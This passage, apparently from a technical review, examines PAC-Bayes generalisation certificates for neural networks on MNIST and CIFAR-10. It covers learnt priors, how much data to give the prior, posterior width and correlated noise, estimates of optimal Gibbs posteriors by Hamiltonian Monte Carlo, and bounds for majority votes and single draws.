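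For neural networks on MNIST, it was clearly worthwhile to use half of the training images to centre the prior. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained an ordinary network on that half from random weights and centred the prior on the result. They used dropout, which switches off random units during training, because the prior otherwise overfitted easily. They then started the posterior from the prior, trained it on all 60,000 images, and computed the certificate on the half not used to train the prior. They did this for a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 600 units and for a convolutional network with four layers, using the four objectives described earlier. In the table, each pair of figures gives the certificate and then the test error of the randomised network.

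| Network and objective | Random centre | Learnt centre | Divergence cost, learnt centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, f_quad | 31.6% / 9.2% | 2.8% / 2.0% | 0.0010 |
| Fully connected, f_lambda | 32.8% / 7.3% | 3.5% / 2.0% | 0.0054 |
| Fully connected, f_classic | 33.0% / 14.1% | 2.8% / 2.3% | 0.0001 |
| Fully connected, f_bbb | 55.2% / 2.9% | 9.7% / 1.8% | 0.0704 |
| Convolutional, f_quad | 21.7% / 5.1% | 1.6% / 1.0% | 0.0001 |
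| Convolutional, f_lambda | 22.0% / 4.0% | 1.9% / 1.1% | 0.0010 |
| Convolutional, f_classic | 22.8% / 8.7% | 1.7% / 1.2% | 0.0000 |
| Convolutional, f_bbb | 36.5% / 1.5% | 5.4% / 1.0% | 0.0398 |

For the fully connected network trained with f_quad, replacing the random prior centre with a learnt one shrinks the gap between certificate and test error from 22 percentage points to less than one. No change of formula or divergence in the previous sections narrows the gap nearly as much. The learnt centre already has a test error of 2.0%, compared with 88% for the random one, so little is left to learn when training the posterior.

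Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also tried Laplace distributions in place of normal ones. If b₀ and b₁ are the scales of the prior and posterior and d is the distance a weight has moved, the divergence for that weight is

log(b₀/b₁) + d/b₀ + (b₁/b₀)·exp(−d/b₁) − 1.

For large moves, the Laplace penalty grows in proportion to the distance a weight moves, whereas the normal penalty grows with the square of that distance. But when prior and posterior have the same width, the Laplace penalty is smaller only for weights that move more than about 1.8 standard deviations, and for small moves it is twice as large. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues saw no consistent difference between the two overall. With random centres, however, the Laplace certificates for the convolutional network were two to eight points higher for all four objectives. With learnt centres, the best certificate was 1.6% for both distributions.

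The CIFAR-10 experiments used only learnt centres, and the prior was learnt from either 50% or 70% of the training images. The three convolutional networks had 9, 13 and 15 layers and between 6 and 13 million weights. Certificates ranged from 16.7% to 29.0% with f_classic, from 18.1% to 30.3% with f_quad and from 21.2% to 37.3% with f_lambda. With f_bbb, which penalises the divergence least, they ranged from 55.7% to 86.3%. The randomised networks' test errors were between 14.1% and 25.4%.

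The published certificates for learnt centres seem slightly too low. In the run with the 16.7% certificate, the prior used 70% of the 50,000 images, leaving 15,000 for the certificate. The randomised network's error on the data was 15.5% and the divergence term was 0.0003. With m = 15,000, these figures give a certificate of 17.1%. The published value is consistent with a confidence term computed for all 50,000 images, and other runs with learnt centres show the same pattern on both datasets. If the published divergence term was also divided by 50,000, the certificate should be about 17.6%. The corrections are larger where the posterior moved further from the prior. Under the same assumption, f_quad's 18.1% certificate for this network would become 20.6%. These corrections do not change the comparison with random centres.

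### How much data should the prior get?

Training the prior on more data gives it a better centre but leaves fewer examples for computing the certificate. In *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021), Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues varied this split on MNIST and five smaller public datasets, using fully connected networks with 100 units per hidden layer. The table shows the certificates for different shares of the training data used for the prior.

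| Dataset | Training examples | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioresponse | 3,000 | 53.1% | 34.4% | 31.4% | 29.1% | 34.5% |
| Spambase | 3,700 | 48.5% | 21.3% | 19.7% | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| HAR | 8,200 | 78.9% | 7.2% | 4.2% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Mammography | 8,900 | 3.8% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Electricity | 36,200 | 44.1% | 24.4% | 23.4% | 23.3% | 22.3% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 32.1% | 8.2% | 4.7% | 3.0% | 2.6% |

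Using the first 10% of the data to centre the prior brings most of the improvement. Beyond that, the best share to use depends on the size of the dataset. When 90% goes to the prior, Bioresponse has only about 300 examples left for the certificate, and its certified error rises by more than five points. MNIST still has 6,000 examples left, and its certified error keeps falling.

Ignoring the union bound is also riskier with small datasets. The study chose among up to 144 ways of building the prior by comparing their certificates, and it mentions no correction for this choice. For Bioresponse, with 1,500 certificate examples, the correction would raise the 29.1% bound by about one percentage point.

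The size of the network mattered much less. On MNIST, going from two hidden layers of 100 units to three of 600 multiplied the number of parameters by 13 but lowered the certificate only from 3.0% to 2.9%. How the prior was trained mattered more, especially when data were scarce. With only a quarter of the MNIST training set, and 10% of that quarter used for the prior, ordinary training of the centre gave a certificate of 11.0%, while mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images, gave 6.5%. But mixup made the certificates worse on the five smaller datasets.

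Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also trained both the centres and widths of priors with f_bbb, which needs its own data-free reference distribution. A reference centred on zero did as well as or slightly better than a randomly centred one on all five of the smaller datasets. This does not conflict with Dziugaite and Roy's experience, because the divergence from the reference is used only to train the prior, not to compute the certificate.

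Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) explain in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* when splitting should help. They consider a fixed training method and bounds in which KL appears linearly, such as the lambda bound with a fixed λ. The data-free prior that gives the lowest expected bound is the average of the posteriors that the method would produce over all possible training sets. Computing this *oracle prior* requires knowing the data distribution. The expected KL divergence between the posterior and the oracle prior equals the mutual information between the weights and the training set, which measures how much the weights reveal about the particular examples.

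A prior built from some of the training data can give a tighter bound than even the oracle prior. Suppose the first 10% of the examples account for half of the information the weights contain about the training set. Using those examples to build the prior halves the expected divergence and reduces the denominator by only a tenth. In general, splitting the data helps when the first part accounts for more than its proportional share of this information, and the excess outweighs a small extra confidence term and any difference in error between the two parts.

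Dziugaite and colleagues constructed a linear classification problem in which the bound depends heavily on whether the prior can use some of the training data. The learner trains on 100 noisy examples, using each once, with decreasing step sizes, so noise in the early examples affects the final weights most. The expected bound is above 1 with the oracle prior and about 0.15 when the prior may depend on the first 24 examples.

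To see whether real networks behave similarly, they trained each network twice from the same random start, once on all the data and once on only the first part. Both runs processed the first images in the same order. They then measured the squared distance between the two sets of final weights, divided by the number of examples left for the certificate. For a fully connected MNIST network, the best share of the data for the prior was above 20%. For LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, it was between 0 and 10% on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. To approximate the oracle, they also built centres by adding fresh images to the first part. Once the first part reached 40% of the data, the fresh images no longer brought the centre any closer to the weights trained on all the data.

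One group of researchers fixed the posterior's centre at the weights from ordinary training on all the data. This made certification harder, because the centre could not stay near the prior to keep the divergence low. Their best MNIST certificate was therefore about 11%, much higher than the figures of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. The longer they trained the network, the looser the bound became. When they minimised the bound directly instead, a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network reached an error of about 20% and a certificate of about 23%, compared with an error of 16% after ordinary training.

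### A held-out bound by another route?

García-Pérez and colleagues avoid learnt priors. They argue that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, using them amounts to training on one part of the data and testing on the other, with PAC-Bayes as an added complication. They cite as evidence the posteriors of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, which have negligible divergence from their priors and, they say, perform no better.

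In the study of six datasets, the total KL divergence is below 1 on every dataset when half the data are used for the prior. This total is the published divergence term multiplied by the number of certificate examples. For MNIST it is about 0.6, the amount added by moving a single weight 1.1 prior standard deviations while the others stay fixed. If the posterior is nearly the same as the prior, measuring its error on the certificate examples is nearly the same as testing it on held-out data.

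A more direct check is to compute a held-out bound from the same examples. The network at the centre of the prior was trained without them, so counting its mistakes on them would give a valid certificate with no divergence term. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues do not report those counts, but the centre's error on the test images is a good substitute. The table compares the resulting held-out bounds with the best published PAC-Bayes certificate for each network, both at 96.5% confidence.

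| Network | Share for prior | Test error, centre of prior | Held-out bound | Test error, randomised network | PAC-Bayes certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 50% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 50% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 50% | 25.2% | 25.7% | 25.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 70% | 21.7% | 22.3% | 21.6% | 23.8% |
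| CIFAR-10, 13 layers | 50% | 19.1% | 19.6% | 18.8% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers | 70% | 15.9% | 16.4% | 15.9% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 50% | 16.9% | 17.3% | 16.9% | 19.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | 14.9% | 15.4% | 14.8% | 16.7% |

The held-out bound is lower in all eight cases, by between 0.4 and 3.3 points, even though the PAC-Bayes figures are probably too low. The held-out bound also applies to an ordinary network with no noise in its weights. Both columns would need the same small correction for choosing among priors. The second stage of training barely improves accuracy. The randomised network's test error is at most 0.3 points below that of the prior's centre, and in one row it is slightly higher.

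With other objectives, the posterior can perform better than the prior. For the 9-layer network with half the data in the prior, training with f_lambda lowered the test error from 25.2% to 23.1%, so the posterior did learn from the remaining images. But its divergence term was 0.061 and its certificate was 37.3%. Training the prior on 70% of the images lowered the error further, to 21.7%, with a held-out bound of 22.3%. On this evidence, the simpler method is better for someone who wants only an accurate network and a tight certificate.

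### What the extra machinery could still offer

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues defend the method on the practical grounds given at the start, that it can learn from all the data and still give a certificate. The posterior trains on every example, but the posteriors with the tightest certificates made little use of the examples that weren't used to train the prior. The choice of how to split the data and the union bound matter most when data are scarce.

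Dziugaite and colleagues agree that anyone who just wants the tightest bound should train on most of the data and hold out a small part. But they want to explain why networks generalise, which a held-out bound cannot do. Their own bounds show that the training method, run on part of the data, produces weights that predict where training on all of it will end. This argument is weaker for a posterior trained to stay close to its prior. The low divergence then explains why the posterior performs about as well as the prior, but not why the prior performs well.

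Other methods avoid splitting the data. In *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018), Dziugaite and Roy let the prior depend on the whole training set if the procedure for choosing it is differentially private. This means that changing any single example cannot change the outcome's probabilities by much. Such a prior behaves almost as if it depended only on the data distribution, so the bound needs only a correction for the privacy level.

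The bounds were far looser than those from splitting. On MNIST, with the same fully connected architecture that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used, the certificate was 21% for a randomised network with a test error of 12%, and 65% for one with a test error of 6%. The training method behind these bounds is also known to be private only in the limit of infinitely many steps. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) describes Catoni's older technique, which allows a prior weighted by the training loss, but reports no known application to neural networks.

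*Recursive PAC-Bayes* keeps the split and tries to recover what it wastes. In the standard method, the final bound depends only on the size of the last part of the data. A prior trained on ten examples and one trained on 30,000 enter the formula in the same way, and nothing in the bound reflects how well the earlier data already support the prior. The new method rewrites the true risk of the posterior Q in terms of the risk of the prior P:

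risk(Q) = [ risk(Q) − γ·risk(P) ] + γ·risk(P),

where γ is a number, usually below 1, fixed without looking at the second part of the data.

The last term is the risk of P. Since P is itself a posterior relative to some data-free prior P₀, a PAC-Bayes bound on its risk can use all n examples, including those that trained P, with a complexity term of KL(P||P₀)/n. The bracket is a difference between two error rates, which the method bounds on the second part of the data with P as the prior. If P and Q mostly err on the same images, this difference varies less from image to image than the error of Q does, so estimating it takes fewer examples. One can split the first part again and bound the risk of P in the same way, repeating this any number of times.

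An ordinary PAC-Bayes-kl bound would not exploit the advantage, because such bounds are "blind" to the variance, as the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) puts it. The bracket requires a bound that exploits low variance, such as the split-kl bound described earlier, so splitting a loss into yes-or-no parts becomes useful for neural networks here.

The first divergence is still large under the recursion, because P has to move from a data-free prior to a network that can classify. For the fully connected MNIST network, a first stage of that kind had a certificate about 22 points above the test error. The recursion multiplies this excess by γ at every later stage. If each γ were one half, five further stages would reduce 22 points to 0.7, although each stage would add some looseness of its own.

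*Recursive PAC-Bayes* reports that the procedure significantly outperformed the state of the art in its experiments. The method can help most when the true risk is well above zero, because the kl bound is already tight when errors are rare. It is therefore more promising for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST, where the best learnt priors leave a gap of about half a percentage point between the bound and the test error.

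## How do the width and shape of the posterior affect the gap?

Besides the centre of the prior, a researcher must choose how much noise the posterior adds to each weight and whether the noise on different weights is correlated.

As Langford and Caruana found with two hidden units, more noise lowers the divergence but causes more errors.

### The cost of narrowing every weight

If a weight's posterior standard deviation is ρ times its prior standard deviation, the difference in width adds ½(ρ² − 1 − 2 log ρ) to the KL divergence. For ρ close to 1 this is about (1 − ρ)², so a slight narrowing adds very little per weight, but a network has many weights. The table shows the increase for 840,000 weights and 60,000 examples, or 14 weights per example. The last column gives the certificate at δ = 0.025 for a network that makes no training errors and whose posterior has the same centre as the prior.

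| Posterior width, relative to prior | KL per weight | Divergence cost | Certificate at zero training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.036 | 3.5% |
| 90% | 0.0104 | 0.145 | 13.5% |
| 80% | 0.0431 | 0.604 | 45% |
| 50% | 0.318 | 4.45 | 99% |

The MNIST network that García-Pérez and colleagues certified at 33.5% has about this many weights, and its entire divergence term was 0.065. Making every weight's standard deviation 10% smaller than the prior's contributes 0.145 to this term, more than twice as much. Adding that to the network's existing term would raise its certificate to about 48%, even if the training error stayed the same.

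The network's total divergence was about 3,900. If the posterior's centre stayed at the prior's, that would be enough to narrow the distribution of every weight by just under 7%. Alternatively, it would be enough to narrow about 2,150 weights to a tenth of the prior's width, leaving the rest unchanged. A posterior with this divergence can therefore be precise about a small fraction of the weights, but not all of them.

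Narrowing the prior along with the posterior avoids a mismatch in width, but it increases the divergence due to the distance between their centres. If the divergence of 3,900 came entirely from that distance, halving both widths would raise it to 15,600, or 0.26 per example. *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (Häusner, Rudzusika and colleagues, 2026) tests a range of shared widths on networks for reconstructing medical images. A standard deviation of 1 ruined the networks' performance, while 0.0003 or less gave a divergence above 10¹⁰.

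### Are small networks cheaper to certify?

If the ratio of posterior to prior width is fixed, the divergence per training example is proportional to the number of weights per example. Making the posterior 10% narrower than the prior for every weight adds 0.145 with 840,000 weights, but only 0.020 with 118,000. The divergence need not grow in proportion to the number of weights, because weights that are not needed for the task can keep their prior distribution and add nothing. This is probably why Dziugaite and Roy's divergence grew by only half when they used seven times as many weights.

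In *Optimal PAC-Bayes Bounds and their Variational Approximations*, Ujváry (2023) argues that small networks have an advantage. On MNIST, a network with 118,000 weights had a divergence term of 0.020 and a certificate of 22.9%, while the much larger fully connected network of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had a divergence term of 0.138 and a certificate of 31.6%. Ujváry suggests that with fewer weights, each one can vary more for the same total divergence.

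Size probably isn't the whole explanation. In their later study of six datasets, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used networks of only about 100,000 weights, and their MNIST certificate with a data-free prior was still 32.1%. The priors also differed in width. Ujváry reports a prior variance of 0.03, or a standard deviation of 0.17, which is more than twice that of the widest prior García-Pérez and colleagues tried. The smaller randomised network also had a higher test error, 12.0% compared with 9.2% for the larger one.

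### Flat minima

How much noise a weight can take depends on how sharply the loss rises when the weight changes. Pitas (2019), in *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation*, works out the best width for a posterior centred on a minimum of the training loss. Near the minimum the loss is roughly quadratic. If its curvature along one weight is h, noise with variance s raises the average loss by ½hs. Suppose that training minimises this increase plus β times the KL divergence, and that the prior variance is v. The best posterior variance then satisfies

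1/s = 1/v + h/β.

With the lambda bound at λ = 1, β is 1/n. A weight with no curvature keeps the prior's width, and a weight with curvature 3β/v gets half the prior's standard deviation. Substituting the best s back into the objective gives the combined price of the extra loss and the narrowing, measured in units of divergence:

½ log(1 + vh/β).

A *flat minimum* is one around which the loss rises slowly in most directions. Flatness helps in the formula because the posterior can stay nearly as wide as the prior for most weights without causing errors. Ujváry notes that researchers usually train these posteriors with stochastic gradient descent because it tends to find flat minima.

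Flatness alone does not guarantee a good certificate. The formula accounts only for width, so the divergence can still be large if a flat minimum is far from the prior's centre. Rescaling a network's weights also changes the curvature without changing any prediction. Pitas notes that a bound measures the flatness of a particular trained network only if the posterior mean stays fixed. Dziugaite and Roy moved the means as well, so their certificates reflect the flatness at a different point from the trained network.

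### When the posterior returns to the prior

If a weight hardly affects the loss, its best posterior has the same centre and width as the prior. This is useful if it happens only to weights the network does not need. If every weight's posterior matches its prior, the randomised network predicts no better than chance. With ten equally common classes, the certified error bound is then about 90.5%, which is valid but uninformative. Some of the CIFAR-10 runs described earlier ended this way.

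Training can get stuck at the prior, even in a very small network. Suppose the output is w₂w₁x, with one weight in each of two layers, and the prior centres both weights on zero. Because the noise on the two weights is independent, the average output is the product of their means times x. Moving one mean while the other stays at zero therefore leaves the average output unchanged. Moving both by m changes it by m²x and adds m²/v to the divergence. If this move reduces the loss by am², it lowers the objective only when a is greater than β/v. When a is less than β/v, the prior itself gives the lowest objective.

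With three layers, the average output changes by m³x while the divergence still grows with m². For small enough moves, the divergence raises the bound more than the change in output lowers it, so gradient descent that starts at the prior cannot leave it, even if a larger move would lower the bound. A wider prior reduces the divergence for a given move, but it also adds noise that weakens the move's effect on the loss.

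Real networks are less symmetrical than this. A prior centred on random weights gives the first gradient steps some direction, though the CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed used such priors. Dziugaite and Roy started the posterior at a trained network instead, so their search did not have to move it away from the prior.

### Correlated noise

Nearly all the certificates so far use *factorised Gaussians*, in which the noise on each weight is independent of the noise on the others. This restricts the noise more than necessary when the loss depends on a combination of weights. Neighbouring pixels in an image of a digit are usually alike, so raising the weight on one pixel and lowering the weight on its neighbour barely changes a neuron's output. To rule out harmful changes, a factorised posterior has to narrow the noise on both weights, while a correlated posterior can still allow large changes of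 this harmless kind.

Treating the weights as independent can, in principle, greatly inflate the divergence. As an example simpler than any real layer, suppose the loss depends only on the sum of 784 weights, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. If vh/β is 100 for each weight, a factorised posterior adds ½ log(101) to the divergence for each one, about 1,809 in total. A correlated posterior narrows only the sum and adds ½ log(1 + 78,400), or about 5.6.

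Correlations are expensive to store. A full table of them for 840,000 weights would have about 350 billion entries, so researchers use restricted versions.

Pitas first tested factorised noise on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using all ten classes and simplified versions with five and two. The networks had two hidden layers, and the posterior mean stayed at the trained weights. Pitas compared a single width for all weights with a separate width for each weight, adjusted by gradient descent. The separate widths improved the bounds negligibly or not at all. Moving the prior's centre from zero to the random starting weights was enough to make the MNIST bounds non-vacuous, but all the CIFAR-10 bounds were vacuous.

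The optimisation was part of the problem. When Pitas computed the widths directly from the curvature formula, the MNIST bounds improved by 5 to 10%. Choosing the prior's widths from the training data as well improved them by another 5 to 10%. This second step makes the bounds invalid as certificates, but it indicates how tight they could be for factorised noise with the best possible prior widths. They were still far from the test error.

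On the MNIST tasks only, Pitas then allowed weights entering the same neuron to be correlated, and estimated the correlations from how the neuron's inputs vary together in the training data. For networks with medium to low training error, the bounds improved by 8.2% on ten-class MNIST, 7.5% on the five-class version and 4.4% on the two-class version. These improvements are relative to the factorised bounds that used the forbidden prior, so the improvement over a valid factorised bound should be larger.

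### The optimal posterior

For some bounds, theorists know the best posterior of any shape. The lambda bound with λ = 1 has its minimum at

Q*(w) = P(w)·exp(−n·L̂(w)) / Z,

where L̂(w) is the training loss and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a *Gibbs distribution*. It weights each setting of the network by its prior probability and penalises it exponentially for its loss. With 60,000 examples, an increase of 0.01 in the loss lowers the density by a factor of e⁶⁰⁰. The distribution can have several peaks, curved ridges and any pattern of correlation.

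The lambda bound of a factorised Gaussian G exceeds that of Q* by 2·KL(G||Q*)/n. Nobody can compute Q* exactly for a neural network, but Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues (2023) estimated it for three small networks in *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*. Ujváry's dissertation describes the same experiments at greater length.

The first task was to sort digits into odd and even, using a network with 20 hidden units and 15,742 weights. The second was to recognise all ten digits in images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels, using a network with two hidden layers of 128 units and 43,018 weights. The third used full-size MNIST images and a network with 118,282 weights. Each task had one version with 60,000 training images and another with half as many. The priors were Gaussians centred on random weights, and the loss in the exponent was the bounded cross-entropy.

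To draw weights from Q*, they used *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, which treats a setting of the weights as a ball on a landscape whose valleys are the regions of high probability. The computer gives the ball a random push, follows its path using the gradient of the loss, and then accepts or rejects the endpoint by a rule that makes the long-run frequencies of the draws match Q*. They ran four separate chains of 5,000 draws, with each draw taking between 50 and 750 gradient steps, and discarded the first 50 draws of each chain. On full MNIST, one chain took about five hours.

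The draws give the training error but not the divergence, which also depends on Z:

KL(Q*||P) = −log Z − n·(average loss under Q*).

Z is the average of exp(−n·L̂(w)) over the prior. Sampling from the prior cannot estimate it, because almost all of the average comes from good networks that the prior almost never produces. Ujváry and colleagues used *thermodynamic integration*, a method from physics. It introduces a number t that raises the influence of the data gradually, from none at t = 0 to full strength at t = 1. The distribution at each stage is proportional to P(w)·exp(−t·n·L̂(w)), and

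−log Z = ∫₀¹ (average of n·L̂(w) at stage t) dt.

They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at between 7 and 13 values of t and joined the results with straight lines to approximate the integral.

### How far to trust the estimates

A certificate requires an upper bound on the divergence, and the method does not strictly provide one. It joins points on the curve of average loss against t with straight lines, which overestimates the integral only if the curve is convex. Ujváry and colleagues offer a proof of convexity, but one of its inequalities is reversed. The curve's second derivative is the third central moment of the total loss, which can be negative. Using the value at the left end of each interval would always overestimate the integral, because the average loss falls as t rises.

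Successive draws in a chain also resemble each other, whereas the usual allowance for sampling assumes independent draws. Ujváry and colleagues handled this in three ways:

- They kept only 1,000 to 3,000 widely spaced draws and treated them as independent.
- They used all 19,800 draws with a confidence interval that is exact only as the number of draws goes to infinity.
- They replaced the estimated divergence with a cautious upper limit. It requires only that the sampled distribution be not much further from Q* than the factorised Gaussian is.

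Separate chains agreed closely, which suggests that they covered the whole distribution, but no such check can prove it. The results are therefore estimates of certificates rather than guarantees.

### Better certificates with similar gaps

For comparison, Ujváry and colleagues trained factorised Gaussians on the same tasks with the lambda bound. Each pair of figures below gives the result for the factorised posterior first and the estimated optimal one second. Test errors are for the randomised networks, and gaps are in percentage points. The certificates come from the PAC-Bayes-kl bound with widely spaced draws. The last column uses the asymptotic interval, the second way of handling the draws.

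| Task | Training images | Test error | Certificate | Gap | Gap, asymptotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 30,000 | 9.8% / 5.6% | 16.0% / 13.4% | 6.2 / 7.8 | 4.4 / 5.0 |
| Odd or even | 60,000 | 9.3% / 4.2% | 16.4% / 10.8% | 7.1 / 6.7 | 5.2 / 2.9 |
| 14 × 14 pixels | 30,000 | 13.2% / 10.1% | 24.5% / 23.8% | 11.3 / 13.7 | 7.4 / 8.0 |
| 14 × 14 pixels | 60,000 | 13.1% / 7.2% | 23.8% / 18.6% | 10.7 / 11.3 | 6.8 / 6.1 |
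| Full MNIST | 30,000 | 12.6% / 9.7% | 23.0% / 22.5% | 10.4 / 12.8 | 7.6 / 7.7 |
| Full MNIST | 60,000 | 12.0% / 6.9% | 22.9% / 17.6% | 10.9 / 10.7 | 7.9 / 5.8 |

Two of these certificates come from the dissertation because the paper's figures for them look wrong. For the optimal posterior on 14 × 14 images with 30,000 examples, the paper has 18.9%, which matches a cross-entropy certificate in the same row. For the factorised posterior on full MNIST with 60,000 examples, it has 20.7%, which would fit about 20,000 draws of the weights, but the other figures used 1,000 to 3,000. The 20.7% figure would make the better posterior seem to widen the gap on full MNIST from 8.7 to 10.7 points, whereas the gap hardly changes with the dissertation's 22.9%.

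The optimal posterior has a lower certificate and a lower test error on every task, but the main estimates of the gap are larger in four cases and only slightly smaller in two. On the odd-or-even task with all the data, the certificate fell by 5.6 points and the test error by 5.1, so most of the improvement in the certificate came from a more accurate randomised network. The divergence term rose from 0.011 to 0.020 on that task and from 0.020 to 0.033 on full MNIST.

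These divergences are probably too high. Since Q* minimises the lambda bound on the cross-entropy, the sum of its training loss and divergence term cannot exceed the sum for the factorised Gaussian. Yet the reported sum for Q* is higher on four of the six tasks, by as much as 0.018 on the 14 × 14 images with 30,000 examples. Ujváry and colleagues also suspect that they overestimated the divergence considerably.

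The asymptotic certificates imply smaller divergences, about 0.020 instead of 0.033 for full MNIST, and these satisfy the rule on all six tasks. With these values, the optimal posterior narrows the gap by 0.7 to 2.4 points when all the data is used and widens it slightly when half is used. Most of the gap on full MNIST remains.

Comparing gaps at different test errors also understates the better posterior's advantage, because making a factorised posterior more accurate normally increases its divergence. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained a factorised posterior with a test error of 7.3% on MNIST, close to the 6.9% here, and its certificate was 32.8%, a gap of more than 25 points. Their network was much larger and their prior was different, so the shape of the posterior explains only some unknown part of the difference.

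Ujváry and colleagues also conclude that the optimal posterior makes better use of data. Going from 30,000 to 60,000 images lowered its certificates by 2.6 to 5.2 points, while those of factorised posteriors hardly changed. They further conclude that factorised posteriors get closer to optimal in deeper networks, but the evidence for this is weak. With all the data, the optimal posterior's advantage was 5.6 points for the network with one hidden layer and 5.2 or 5.3 for those with two, and the tasks also differed.

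The optimal posterior in these experiments minimises the lambda bound on the cross-entropy with λ fixed at 1, so it is not quite the best one for the certificates in the table, which use the PAC-Bayes-kl bound on the classification error. A posterior optimised directly for the classification error could give tighter certificates, but it would be harder to sample, because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs a gradient and the classification error does not provide a useful one.

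### Richer posteriors since 2024

Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, study the optimal kind of posterior mathematically instead of sampling from it. Their bound contains an integral over all the weights, much like Z. They analyse it with singular learning theory, which deals with models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. In such models, the volume of good settings near the minimum can be much larger than the number of weights suggests, which lowers the divergence. For ReLU networks, they report bounds substantially tighter than classical ones based on the complexity of the whole family. Classical bounds are usually vacuous for networks, so this improvement does not show that the new bounds come close to the test error.

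Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, build correlations into a posterior that ordinary gradient descent can train. They write each m × n weight matrix as a product ABᵀ, where A and B each have r columns, and put independent Gaussian noise on the entries of A and B, so weights that share an entry of A or B vary together. For a layer with 784 inputs and 600 outputs, r = 10 reduces the number of noisy quantities from 470,400 to 13,840. The complexity term in their bound grows with √(r(m + n)) instead of √(mn), so for this layer it would be about a sixth as large if the constants were the same.

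However, this method limits the network to weight matrices of rank r or less. If the best matrix needs a higher rank, the error rises, and Toure and Stephens bound the increase using the singular values that the product leaves out. They find that these values fall quickly in the networks they examined. Their method both reduces the number of parameters and correlates the noise, so a tighter bound would not show how much of the improvement came from the shape of the posterior.

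## What is lost by certifying a noisy network instead of the trained one?

A PAC-Bayes certificate covers the randomised network, but people usually deploy the mean network or a majority vote over many draws. For this reason, Leblanc and Germain (2025) consider classical PAC-Bayes unusable in many practical situations (*A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes*).

### Why the certificate does not transfer

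The certificate limits only the average error over the posterior. Any single setting of continuous weights, including the mean, has probability zero, so its error could be anything without changing that average. The certificate therefore does not limit the mean network's error, even though on MNIST that network usually makes fewer test errors than the randomised one.

In a network with two weights and output w₂w₁x, half of the posterior might lie close to the weights (1, 1) and the other half close to (−1, −1). Nearly every draw would then give an output close to x, but the network with the mean weights, (0, 0), would output zero for every input. The Gaussian posteriors used for real networks have only one peak, which makes this failure less likely, but the PAC-Bayes theorem does not rule it out.

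The noisy network's certificate would also hold for the trained network if the loss were a convex function of the weights, because the loss at the mean weights could not exceed the average loss. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, start from this case and note that it does not apply to typical neural networks.

### A vote doubles the bound

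For a majority vote there is a general conversion. Suppose there are two classes, and let e(x) be the share of the posterior's draws that misclassify an example x. The vote is wrong only if at least half of the draws are wrong, and 2e(x) is then at least 1. If the vote is right, its error is 0, which 2e(x) cannot be below. The vote's error on any example is therefore at most 2e(x), and averaging over the data distribution gives

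true risk of the vote ≤ 2 × true risk of the randomised network.

This also works for ten classes, because if a wrong class gets at least as many votes as the correct one, the correct class has at most half of the votes.

The conversion doubles the certificate for Dziugaite and Roy's 600-unit network from 16.1% to 32.2%. For the fully connected MNIST network that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues certified at 31.6%, it gives 63.2%, while a vote over 100 draws had a test error of 5.7%. The randomised version of that network had a test error of 9.2%, so even a certificate equal to its true risk would give about 18% for the vote.

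The factor of two is the best possible without more information about the draws. If half of them fail on the same 10% of images and the rest never fail, the randomised network has an error of 5% and the vote can have an error of 10%. If each draw instead fails on its own random 5% of images, the randomised network's error is still 5%, but the vote is almost never wrong.

Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, analyse a bound that uses this information, called the C-bound. Let r be the randomised network's true risk, and let d be the probability that two independent draws disagree about a fresh example. For two classes and r below one half,

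true risk of the vote ≤ 1 − (1 − 2r)²/(1 − 2d).

The C-bound is lower than 2r exactly when d is greater than r. With r = 10%, it is 8.6% if the draws disagree on d = 15% of examples and 28.9% if they disagree on d = 5%.

However, r and d also need certificates. Two draws can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so in the 600-unit network, with its training error of 2.8%, they disagree on at most 5.4% of the training images. A certified lower limit on d would be smaller still. Combining d = 5.4% with the certified r of 16.1% gives 48%, which is worse than the 32% from doubling r. The C-bound needs a tighter estimate of r than this certificate provides.

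### Certifying a single draw

Another option is to draw one set of weights from the posterior, keep it, and certify that network. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* traces such bounds, also called *disintegrated* bounds, to Catoni.

They need only a small change to the proof of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. That proof limits X, the average of exp(n·kl(L̂(w)||L(w))) over the prior. One can rewrite this as an average over the posterior by multiplying by P(w)/Q(w), and then apply Markov's inequality to the data and the draw together. With probability at least 1 − δ over both,

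kl(L̂(w)||L(w)) ≤ ( log(Q(w)/P(w)) + log(2√n/δ) ) / n.

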